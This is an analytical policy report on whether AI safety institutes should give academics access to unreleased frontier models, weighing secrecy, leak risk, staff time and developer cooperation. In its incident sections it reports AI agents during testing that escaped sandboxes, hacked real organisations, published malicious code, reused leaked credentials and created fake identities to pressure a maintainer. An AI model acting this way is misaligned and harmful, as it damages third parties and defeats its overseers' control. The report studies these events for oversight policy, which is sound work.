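In October 2024, UK AISI was still working out how to disclose findings that might relate to national security, which it might not be able to share fully even with the model's developer. For example, it might tell the developer to fix how its model handles long documents without explaining why the red team had tried them. It could tell more to any of the developer's employees who had the right clearance.

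An academic without clearance would learn nothing about a classified finding until the government declassified it or released a version without the intelligence. An academic with clearance and a reason to know could hear about it sooner but could not publish it. The American agreements support testing in classified settings, so the same problem could arise in the United States.

This secrecy is partly a result of running tests that only a government can run. DSIT argued in its founding paper that tests related to national security require "access to very sensitive knowledge". The UK institute works with Britain's national security agencies to identify threats, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A university could test whether a model answers a chemistry question, but would find it much harder to judge whether the answer would help a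 particular hostile group.

Officials can also classify too much. The 2009 American executive order on classification forbids them to classify information to prevent embarrassment, or to classify basic research not clearly related to national security. But outsiders can't easily challenge a decision about material they haven't seen.

### Findings that would help an attacker

An institute may be allowed to publish a flaw but decide that doing so would be dangerous. With ordinary software, security researchers tell the maker privately, allow time for a repair, often 90 days, and then publish. In a September 2025 post listed on its website, the UK institute explored with the NCSC how to adapt this routine to AI safeguards.

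AI safeguards are harder to fix completely than ordinary software. A patch can often permanently fix a software vulnerability, but retraining a model may only make an attack work less often. The same attack may also work on other companies' models.

Suppose the developer in the invented case repairs the filter two days before release. The institute could announce on release day that it had found a serious flaw and that the developer had fixed it. A computer scientist would learn that such flaws exist but not how to reproduce this one.

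The institute would have to find out whether the method worked on rival models before it could publish it safely. If it did, the institute would want to warn their developers, which might mean revealing one company's weakness to its competitors. DSIT anticipated something like this in 2023, when it suggested that the institute could be a "trusted intermediary" between firms that can't easily share information. If the developers cooperated, the method might be safe to publish within a few months. But if it also worked on open-weight models that people had already downloaded, the institute might have to keep it secret for years.

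AISI also keeps some information secret to protect its tests. It does not publish the full scope of its methods or research objectives, which makes its mistakes harder for academics to find.

The institutes and their partners have sometimes published a small, safer sample of attacks, such as the 95 successful ones from the second public contest. Neither institute has published detailed criteria for when a result is too dangerous to release, so an academic who is refused a result can't easily tell whether it was dangerous or merely embarrassing.

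### Does secrecy protect companies more than the public?

The Star reported that the UK institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. Each developer can learn about the gaps in its own model, but a hospital choosing between two of those models can't see a full list. Charnock and colleagues count reputational damage among the risks developers run when they give evaluators deeper access. But the hospital may need the same information that would damage a developer's reputation.

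The argument for confidentiality is that institutes would learn less if developers expected them to publish their secrets. For the joint work published in 2025, the companies gave the UK institute private tools and details of their safeguards. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work with several developers could accidentally pass knowledge from one to another, which is a fair reason for non-disclosure agreements. Publishing a flaw before the developer has fixed it could also hurt the public more than the company.

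This reply is convincing for a filter's design and for flaws that attackers can still exploit, but much weaker for the agreements themselves. Google DeepMind signed a memorandum that the British government published, so at least one developer accepts some openness about terms. The institutes could publish only the clauses about who may review a report and for how long, without revealing anything about how any model works.

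Keeping old findings secret is hard to justify on security or commercial grounds, since a repaired flaw in a retired model usually has little value to an attacker or a competitor. An institute could publish a list of flaws showing the developer, the severity, and the dates the institute reported each flaw and the developer repaired it, without describing the attack method. Academics could not reproduce the attacks from this list, but they could measure how quickly each company fixes what the institute finds.

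## Would admitting outside researchers weaken security or slow testing?

Admitting outside researchers would probably weaken security and slow testing a little, depending on what they can do with a model and who supervises them. Each extra login could be stolen, and staff who may have only days to finish their own tests would have to help the newcomers. An institute might therefore reasonably hesitate to share a developer's model even if it were legally free to do so.

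### The security case

A hostile state or a competitor with a copy of a frontier model could remove its safeguards and run it indefinitely. A much weaker model has already leaked. In February 2023 Meta sent LLaMA, which it was still developing, to approved outside researchers, and the complete model then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.

The LLaMA leak is the best evidence for caution, because Meta had sent the model to the sort of people an institute might admit. But those people had their own copies, and a researcher who can only send prompts to a model on someone else's server has no copy to post online.

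Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) use the LLaMA case as an example of accidental exposure in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They wrote the report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google. Between October and December 2025, they consulted 39 experts from developers, testing organisations, government and civil society, either individually or in three online workshops. The workshops covered, in turn, defining the risks, matching them to kinds of access, and reducing them. Participants also commented on drafts between sessions.

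The main product is the Access–Risk Matrix, a grid that rates how much each kind of access helps each kind of attack or accident. "High" means that the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that it helps significantly, and "low" that it helps only indirectly. These are some of the ratings, with a dash where the matrix gives none:

| What the tester can do | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Getting round safeguards | Accidental exposure | Stolen login | Access that outlasts permission |
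|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and read outputs | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Read the model's internals | High | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| See test data and results | – | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |

Hurel and colleagues judge the ability to change a model's internals to be the most dangerous kind of access, and prompting and seeing test results to be the least dangerous overall. Many academic projects need no more than prompting and test results.

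Prompting still gets a medium rating for theft because of distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk and trains a copy on them. It is rated high for bypassing safeguards, but that rating is harder to apply to safety researchers, who are often trying to bypass them. The danger in their case is that someone else gets hold of a method that works.

The last row matters for institutes that would rather share results than models, because a confidential list of a model's weaknesses is useful to an attacker and a researcher can lose it as easily as any other document.

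The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Their report also covers companies and independent researchers who test closed models, but leaves out government regulators. It mostly assumes that a developer deals directly with an evaluator. An institute that passed its access on to academics would add a third party, and someone would have to decide whether the developer or the institute cancels an academic's login.

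Hurel and colleagues found that stolen logins and access that outlasts its permission make every other risk worse, so they treat managing and revoking access as a core protection for any kind of test. They recommend logins that expire automatically, a checklist for the end of each project, and searches for dormant accounts. They also want someone to record and review what evaluators do while connected. Universities would need to take removing old logins seriously because their researchers move often, and a doctoral student who graduates in June should not still have a working login in October.

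The first recommendation in RUSI's online summary of the report is "Do not let security concerns impede safety-critical evaluation". This supports admitting a team that wants to check a model's safeguards against biological weapons. It is a weaker argument for admitting a team that studies how chatbots use metaphor, because few people would call that work safety-critical. RUSI calls for removing "unnecessary" barriers, so an institute could accept the recommendation and still turn away most applicants.

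### How much risk would extra users add?

Hurel and colleagues note that disclosure of incidents is limited, so there is little basis for estimating how often testers cause leaks.

If each user has a 0.1% chance of causing a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak among n users is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 2.0% for an institute with 20 users and about 11.3% for one with 120, so admitting 100 academics on the same terms as 20 staff would make a leak more than five times as likely.

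If the academics instead work under controls that cut each one's risk to 0.01%, the total is about 3.0% (1 − 0.999²⁰ × 0.9999¹⁰⁰), and the original 20 users account for about two-thirds of it. If the same controls worked as well for those 20, the total for all 120 people would fall to about 1.2%, less than the risk from the 20 alone without the controls. Staff may need deeper access than such controls allow, but an institute worried about leaks should review its staff's access as well as its visitors'.

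An institute could also start with far fewer academics. Adding five with no extra controls would raise the chance of a leak from 2.0% to about 2.5%.

The formula assumes that leaks are independent, meaning that one user's leak doesn't change the chance of another's. This is doubtful, because the users would probably share a login system, a server and a set of instructions. If there were a 5% chance each year that the controls failed for all 100 academics at once, returning each to a 0.1% risk, the overall chance of a leak would be about 3.4% instead of 3.0%. The increase is small, but a shared fault could also cause several leaks together.

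The formula also treats all leaks alike, although a stolen copy of the model could be a disaster and a stolen table of scores would merely be embarrassing. An institute that gives academics only prompts and outputs therefore reduces both the chance that they cause a leak and the damage a leak could do.

### The UK institute's accident in July 2026

On 28 July 2026 the UK institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had been comparing two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. In ten of those runs, AI agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

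In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, then created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. In a separate run, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login token that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible, according to OpenAI (2026).

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' cyber filters. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had no live monitoring designed for the test. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as impossible to solve by legitimate means.

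Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

This accident weakens any argument that models are safe if only trained government staff handle them, but it doesn't show that academics would be safer. A university group with no security team might have taken longer to notice, or not recognised the traffic at all.

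It also shows how one mistake can hold up everyone else's work. The institute disabled internal access to its most capable models on the day of the discovery. Eastern Eye reported that the institute then suspended further tests of Mythos and referred itself to the National Cyber Security Centre and the Information Commissioner's Office. If a visiting academic had caused the accident, the institute's staff would presumably have lost the same testing time.

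### The breaches in Irregular's tests

Models from four developers broke into real organisations during tests run or built by Irregular, the security company that worked for the UK institute in 2024. The cases known so far arose from its work for the developers, not for an institute.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but they did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular that neither company noticed for months.

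In four of the six runs, the invented target company had the same name as a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real site. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran during the hour it was available.

Models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations in Irregular's tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Google's case took longer to emerge. Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May 2026, but Google confirmed this only in September, after a Wall Street Journal report, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that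 Google thought the breaches didn't warrant public disclosure because they caused the companies no harm.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the main problem to a single test scenario that several customers used. Shared faults like this make the independence assumption unsafe. The developers had separate staff and models, but one badly chosen company name and one open connection affected several of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic later searched more widely and found four cases, all in tests by the same partner.

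The most relevant detail for academics is that two experienced organisations each misunderstood how the test environment worked. If an institute let 20 universities build their own environments, the same confusion could arise in any of them. If the institute ran one environment for all 20, it would have less to check, but any fault it missed would affect every university.

None of these accidents involved an academic or the theft of a model, so they are poor evidence about whether academics leak. In each case, the model itself behaved in a way its developer did not intend. Hurel and colleagues largely set such cases aside, and the matrix covers people who misuse or mishandle their access.

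The risk of this kind of accident depends more on the experiment than on how many people have access. An economist who asks a model 5,000 survey questions, with no tools or internet connection, adds almost no risk, while a computer scientist who runs a hacking agent 100 times could add a good deal, even if no other outside researcher is using the institute's access.

### Short testing windows and few staff

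After the UK institute's accident, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, said that detecting a problem afterwards "will not be enough", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. The institute is introducing live monitoring that can block an agent's actions. It will also require staff to justify internet access for each test and to check that the intended solution works. These safeguards take time, and an academic's experiment would need them too.

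Cyber tests are particularly hard to supervise. Irregular points out that ordinary security tools flag most of what a model does in them, because the model is supposed to be attacking something. Someone who understands the test has to separate the permitted attacks from the others. The accidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

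Testers often have very little time. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours before a release to run thousands of simulations on several models, and the UK institute once had less than a week with an Anthropic model. An academic who arrived mid-test with a new experiment would compete with staff for computing power, any limited allowance of queries, and the attention of whoever knows the system best.

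Hosting outside researchers would take a modest share of staff time at a large institute but would be harder for a small one to manage. If each visiting academic takes up half a day of a staff member's week, twenty academics would use ten staff days a week, or two full-time posts. That is about 2% of the UK institute's technical staff of 100 or so, and nearly 7% of the US centre's team if it has roughly 30 people. Only some of the staff can supervise an attack on a frontier model, so those people would give up a larger share of their time.

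Developers may add to an institute's work. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would review how it handles outside testing, including how it agrees on the scope of a test, assesses requests for internet access and sets conditions for stopping a test. An institute would probably have to settle these points for each academic project as well as for its own.

Much of this burden depends on timing. A test meant to influence a release has to happen before the release, but a study of why a safeguard failed can often wait a month. Academics who began after the staff had finished would compete with them much less, though they would lose the chance to warn the developer in time. Longer stays would also help, because someone who needs two weeks of training takes up more staff time than they save in a one-week test but might save the staff a lot of work over a year.

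Academics could also take on some of the work that the accidents created. The institute is auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. Academics could help read the records of those evaluations, if the institute was willing to share them and removed any personal data first.

### Should the UK institute take this on?

In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue that the institute must not overstretch its technical staff, who are its most critical asset. They want it to concentrate on work where it adds something unique and to avoid, for example, becoming a research funder. Writing in November 2026, after the institute had lost early access to new American models for 17 days, they argue that it can no longer count on that access and should develop other strengths.

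The advice comes late, since the institute already leads a £27 million research fund. Funding also may not overstretch technical staff, because much of the work of a grant programme is administration, which other people can do. The Alignment Project does use researchers as sponsors, but supervising someone who is using an unreleased model would take more of their time than advising a grantee. Overstretch is therefore a stronger objection to sharing models than to giving grants.

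But Cavanaugh and Camilleri still want the institute to work with outsiders. They want it to help British companies become trusted testers and to set requirements for firms that assess AI in critical infrastructure. They also want it to develop a research programme with ARIA, the government's agency for ambitious, high-risk research, on subjects such as tracing what AI agents have done. This work would also take up technical staff's time, so their disagreement with someone who wants to admit academics is about which outsiders should get that time.

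The best argument for admitting academics is that they bring skills the institute lacks and ask questions it hasn't thought of. Hurel and colleagues argue that commercial pressure and the pace of development can leave developers with blind spots. A government institute doesn't face that commercial pressure, but it works to the same release dates and chooses its questions with national security in mind.

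In the July accident, for example, one agent switched to Danish after working out a system administrator's nationality, according to Eastern Eye. The institute had meant to measure hacking but also got evidence about impersonation, including the first attempts it had seen to deceive real people. A linguist or a psychologist who studies fraud might learn more from those messages than a security engineer would. They might also have asked beforehand what a persistent agent would do if it could write to strangers, although that question is easier to think of in hindsight.

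The UK institute plans to have METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, independently review the accident. Anthropic has been discussing a similar review with METR that would include all the transcripts and some use of the models. METR already works with developers, so this doesn't prove that the institute or Anthropic would welcome a university. But briefing METR will also take staff time, and both evidently think an independent check is worth that time.

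## Would opening the institutes to academics cost them developers' cooperation?

An institute probably wouldn't lose developers' cooperation by working with academics if it got the developer's consent and started with a few people. No institute is known to have lost access to a model for this reason. But no institute is known to have given an academic a login to a named, unreleased model either, so nobody has really tried the arrangement people worry about, and the evidence on both sides is indirect.

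The worry makes most sense as an argument with three premises:

- Developers can stop giving an institute their models whenever they like.
- Developers would see academics as an added cost, because academics might leak secrets, publish embarrassing results or have ties to rival companies.
- The institute could offer developers nothing to offset that cost.

If all three were true, an institute that admitted academics could expect to lose some access, but not necessarily all of it. A developer that cooperates voluntarily presumably thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. A new drawback gives it a reason to quit only if it is large enough to reverse that balance, and only the companies know how large that is. A developer could also react to a smaller drawback by supplying a model a few days later or leaving its safeguards on, and outsiders would probably never hear about it.

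### Can developers withdraw at will?

Developers can stop cooperating with the British institute, and changing that would take legislation, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. The American agreements are also voluntary, though their secrecy makes it hard to tell how much notice a developer would have to give before withdrawing.

The events of 2026 showed that a developer may also stop cooperating because its own government asks it to. In June, Anthropic withdrew two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of a directive from the US Commerce Department. The models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Westminster Brief reports that on 16 June, after the order, a British minister told the House of Lords that the UK institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to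 both Mythos and Fable before their release.

OpenAI limited the release of its next model at the administration's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed a CNBC report that both companies needed government approval for the partners who received their restricted models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed. The same month, the House of Commons science committee warned that even allies could cut Britain off from critical technologies, MLex reported.

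### How Britain lost early access in September 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without giving it to the UK institute. According to ITPro, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, although similar American organisations had received the model. British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit.

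Henry de Zoete, by then the institute's director, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, about the matter. Kelly reported that, according to de Zoete, Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes another passage of the letter, in which de Zoete credits the institute's "trusted relationships" with letting it test models that represent jumps in capability across the industry. He gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as an example of a model it had tested before release.

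De Zoete also wrote that the institute was in "daily conversation" with companies, including Anthropic. Members of Parliament had more trouble arranging a meeting with it. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained on 7 September that the institute had taken until that week to confirm a meeting request made in July, and had then proposed a date when members were away.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until American authorities had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. According to Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of the Politico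 article, the companies had to either withhold models from one of the world's best-resourced government testers or risk displeasing the White House.

The sourcing is fairly good. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports that Politico relied on one person familiar with the matter and one senior American official. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official then confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, although the British government played down the likely effect.

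The American official called the request "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", but the UK institute had tested GPT-6 Astra in late August, before its release. Either American testers had already finished with Astra, or the policy was newer or less consistent than the official implied.

### How access came back

The White House reversed the ban on or shortly before 11 October, the day Butcher (2026) reported the change in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, citing The Telegraph. The reversal followed lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Narayan partly credited a recent summit with King Charles III that had brought ministers and technology executives together.

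In a speech on 12 October, Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". Argon is a Google model, and Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so his statement left it unclear whether Anthropic had supplied Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express noted that he did not list all the models, and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

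Better evidence came in November, when the institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards turned off. By then, at least one of the two companies was again supplying the kind of model the institute most needs.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, but it probably lasted longer. Kelly connects the request with models that the two companies released on 22 September, two days before anyone reported it. For Mythos 5.1 alone, the gap was at least 40 days.

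Reporters asked Narayan whether the new arrangement would last. He said that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but he was very confident that the tests would continue.

This episode shows that the institute's access is fragile. A policy change in Washington interrupted it without any reported quarrel between the institute and a developer, and lobbying restored it within weeks. But the episode provides almost no evidence on whether working with academics puts that access at risk. No report attributes the loss to a leak, a grant, a joint study or anything else the institute did with outside researchers, and an institute with no university partners would presumably have lost the same models.

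It does suggest that an institute might need the US government's approval as well as the developer's consent. Earlier in 2026 the government had barred Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. If that rule returned, a British university group couldn't use the models even if Anthropic agreed, and an American group might have to exclude its foreign doctoral students.

### Would developers mind academics?

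A few academics who could only send prompts and read outputs would add little to the risk of a leak. A developer could still refuse even that small risk, because it would suffer most of the damage from a leak.

The effect of bad publicity on developers' cooperation is easier to test, because the UK institute has caused them some. On 4 August 2026 AISI published its account of the July accident, which involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI still let the institute test GPT-6 Astra a few weeks later.

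Anthropic's model had behaved worse than OpenAI's, and four weeks after the report Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. It also withheld the model from every other organisation outside the United States, which a grudge against one institute wouldn't explain, though it gave no reason and the report could have played a part. OpenAI's behaviour is therefore decent evidence that developers can tolerate some embarrassment. It is weaker evidence that they would tolerate it from academics, whose careers may depend on being first to publish a striking failure.

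Ties to rivals are a real problem in universities, where a professor may consult for one company and have students who go on to work for another, but people connected with public bodies have similar ties. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, objected to Matt Clifford's plan to remain chair of the research agency ARIA while taking a senior role at Anthropic. In the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what would prevent the sharing of commercially valuable information.

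Officials have also advised Rishi Sunak, who founded the UK institute, on a position at Anthropic. The *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* found no suggestion that he had acted in office in expectation of the job. There is no sign that Anthropic's rivals have held back models because of either man. But neither man's role is known to involve using the rivals' models, whereas an academic tester's work would.

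### How developers have behaved so far

In 2024, press reports described developers as reluctant to give the UK institute early access to their models. That reluctance can't have been a reaction to academics using the models, because the institute had not offered academics access. It also seems to have faded as the institute proved itself. Narayan told Parliament, in an answer published by Parallel Parliament, that the institute had tested more than 30 models by October 2025. In the meantime, it had started two funds open to academics and published with university co-authors. This work did not visibly deter developers, but it also did not require them to trust academics with unreleased models.

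The public attack contest of 2025 comes closer to a test, because developers helped sponsor it and some of the models were unreleased. The entrants were vetted less than any academic an institute would probably admit, but they also had much less freedom and didn't know whose model they were attacking. Developers apparently care more about what outsiders can do and say than about whether they work for the government.

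In July 2026 Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations after discovering that its models had broken into real organisations during tests. No academic was to blame for those accidents, but a developer may respond to one bad test by stopping many others, including tests by people who had nothing to do with it. An institute that hosted a university project could therefore put its own work at risk if the project caused an accident.

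Two months later, however, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. That same month, Britain went without Mythos 5.1. So a company can admit outsiders it chooses while withholding a model from a government institute.

The pledges may not help academics much. If developers fill the new places with the few organisations they know, a university group with a question that developers find awkward will be no better off. Jordan Schneider, Nathan Lambert and Jasmine Sun discussed who should get this kind of inside access on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* podcast in September 2026, and the episode's summary refers to METR's "monopoly on trust".

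Still, a pledge to host evaluators is stronger evidence of willingness than the companies' money for the Alignment Project, because it involves access. The pledge would be even stronger evidence if the companies had to accept evaluators they had not chosen.

### What can the institutes offer in return?

An institute already offers developers several benefits that they would keep if it admitted academics, most obviously free testing by specialists. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the British institute's staff have found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. The staff can also use secret intelligence about real attackers, which a company can't easily buy.

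Cooperation has political benefits for developers too. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) notes that the announcement of the US centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 came a day after reports that the administration was considering pre-clearance of new models. A company that wants to avoid compulsory testing has a good reason to take part in voluntary testing, and it would still have that reason if the centre brought in outside academics.

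American industry has also campaigned for the US institute. In July 2024 more than 45 companies, universities and other groups asked Congress to authorise it in law, according to *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress* (Gastfriend, 2024). That October, ITI, a technology trade association, and ARI, an advocacy group, wrote a follow-up letter praising its work "in close partnership with a cross-section of stakeholders" (ITI and ARI, 2024). NIST was then promising to involve academics through its consortium, which evidently didn't deter these companies. But the institute they endorsed asked universities for advice, and developers give up much less by accepting that than by lending universities a model.

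Academics could make an institute more useful to developers, since outside testers can find faults in time for a developer to fix them, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. If a university linguist with access to a new model found that its safeguards failed in Welsh, the developer would benefit. Other research, such as a study of whether a company exaggerates its safety record, might be valuable to the public but worth nothing to the company.

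So the institutes do have something to offer developers. Whether it is enough depends on the project, and a developer is likely to value academics who find faults privately more than those who publish them.

### The case for caution

Access to developers' models sets an institute apart from a university. The possible gain from admitting a few academics is much smaller than the harm from losing that access, so even a low chance of offending a developer could outweigh the gain.

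An institute can accept a higher chance of losing access if the loss would be short. Suppose academics would make a year of the institute's testing 5% more valuable. If a quarrel would end all its access for three years, the institute should admit them only if doing so raised the yearly chance of such a quarrel by less than about 1.7 percentage points (0.05 ÷ 3). If a quarrel would end its access for only 17 days, or 4.7% of a year, admitting them would be worthwhile even if it caused one every year.

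The second calculation is too generous, because some days matter much more than others. An institute shut out for the 17 days before a major release could miss the whole test. Developers also don't have to say why they are withholding a model. If Anthropic could withhold Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute a reason, a developer that disliked an academic's paper could do the same, and the institute might never learn that the paper was the cause.

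The case for caution is stronger in Britain now because the institute has only recently recovered its access and needs both American companies and the White House to stay content. A minister who had just spent weeks lobbying Washington would be unhappy if the institute then sent a model to 20 universities.

### Why the fear may be overstated

An institute could avoid much of this worry by asking the developer before admitting academics. A developer that dislikes the idea could refuse and keep working with the institute's staff, and it would have little reason to end a useful arrangement over a request. The institute could ask for one named person to do one project after the model's release, with no right to see the model's internals.

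The known interruptions also had other causes. Britain lost access in September, reportedly because of US policy, and Anthropic halted outside cyber tests in July because of accidents. Developers have sponsored a public contest, paid for academic research and let non-profits test unreleased models, and Anthropic agreed in its memorandum with Australia to work with universities. An institute that turns academics away to protect its access may be guarding against something that has never happened, while remaining exposed to policy changes and accidents.

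However, asking for a developer's consent lets it choose its examiners, and it will prefer the ones who seem friendly. An institute could limit this by proposing several qualified academics and requiring a written reason for each refusal. Even so, a professor who had just published a harsh paper about a company would probably not get to test its next model.

I think this argument is stronger than the case for caution, as long as the institute starts small and gets consent. It doesn't support giving out logins without restrictions.

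### Should the law require access instead?

A third view is that the law should require developers to let an institute and its approved researchers test their models, so that access does not depend on goodwill. A developer could not then cut off the institute for admitting a researcher the developer disliked, and the institute would have less reason to soften its criticism.

Support for legal duties grew during 2026. In October, 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter arguing that voluntary commitments are not enough. Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026) reports that they want a body to set industry-wide containment standards and publicly report serious incidents. They also want frontier models to start out isolated from external networks and under independent supervision. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018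 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign because he thinks the recent incidents mostly reflect engineering mistakes.

Onwurah asked Narayan in September whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether the government was considering statutory requirements. In the Commons that May, a minister had defended the existing mix of regulation and voluntary requirements. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, objected that the institute's pre-release analysis had not prevented Grok, xAI's model, from producing over 3 million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief. A right of access would not by itself prevent such cases, because testers who find a fault can't stop a release unless the law gives someone the power to delay it.

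Parliament could require tests before a company sells a model in Britain, but such a law might not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which was available only to American organisations. If the British government demanded a model that the US government had told the company to withhold, the company could delay its British launch. Developers might also supply only what the law required, without the private tools and conversations with staff that they now provide voluntarily.

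Compulsory access for an institute would not automatically extend to academics, either. The American AI Security Act, for example, would send models to the NSA. The EU's AI Act comes closer to including academics, because it lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. Under another European law, the Digital Services Act, regulators vet researchers for independence and data security, then require very large online platforms to give them data for studies of systemic risks. Legislators could copy this scheme for AI, but it would have to cover the use of models as well as data.

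Publishing the rules would be a more modest step. On 9 September 2026, a coalition asked President Trump to release the confidential framework for reviewing frontier models (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Publication wouldn't require developers to give anyone access, but academics would at least learn whether the rules exclude them.

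### Which observations would decide between these views?

To gauge the effect on cooperation, an institute could ask each developer to accept a few named academics. It could then record how many days before release each model arrived, whether the model's safeguards were off, and whether institute staff could fine-tune it.

| Event | If caution is right | If the fear is overstated | If access needs a law |
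|---|---|---|---|
| An institute asks developers to admit named academics | Some refuse and give the institute less access afterwards | Some agree, and the others carry on as before | Developers agree only to academics they expect to be friendly |
| An academic publishes an embarrassing result | That developer supplies its next model later, or not at all | The next model arrives as usual | The developer keeps supplying the institute but rejects that academic |
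| Washington again asks developers to withhold models | Tells us little | Tells us little | The European Commission can still test models on its market while Britain waits |

The results would take time to interpret, because there are so few developers. If an institute picked three of six at random for a pilot with academics, the clearest possible result would be for all three to cut its access by more than any of the other three did. Yet that would happen by chance one time in 20 even if the academics made no difference. The institute would also have to allow for changes in American policy, which could easily have a larger effect than the academics. Asking developers for their reasons would help, though Anthropic's silence over Mythos 5.1 suggests they won't always answer.

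## How could an institute give academics access without handing over the model?

An institute could let academics use a model in its own secure room, run their tests for them, or put the model and the test into a computer system that neither side can look inside. None of these designs gives the academic the model's weights, the internal numbers that a thief would need to copy it. All three require the developer's consent, and no institute is known to offer any of them to academics.

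### Working in the institute's secure room

Britain already lets outside researchers analyse confidential business records under similar rules. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs a Secure Research Service for records too sensitive to publish. The UK Statistics Authority accredits the researchers and keeps a public register of their projects. One registered project, a London School of Economics study of earnings in different regions, used the Annual Respondents Database, a collection of firms' answers to official surveys.

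The service follows a framework called the Five Safes. Most of its rules would also suit an unreleased model.

| | Rule for confidential records | Possible rule for an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | The research is lawful, ethical, transparent and in the public interest | The same, and the product on sale would not be enough |
| Safe people | Researchers show qualifications or experience, and may have to pass a course | The same, and they don't work for a rival developer |
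| Safe settings | Researchers work only in approved places, under monitoring | They use a terminal at the institute, and the model has no internet access |
| Safe data | Staff remove details that could identify a person or firm | No close equivalent |
| Safe outputs | Staff check that the results don't identify anyone | Staff check for working attacks and developers' secrets |

The body that owns the data must also agree to each project, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Framework Frequently Asked Questions*. The data owner decides whether researchers may work from home or must use a secure room, and a project that combines datasets must follow the strictest of their rules. ONS has secure rooms in Hampshire and South Wales, open from 9am to 4pm on weekdays, and researchers can also book small ones called SafePods, mostly at universities. Researchers may not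 connect from abroad, and they may use their phones only to receive a login code.

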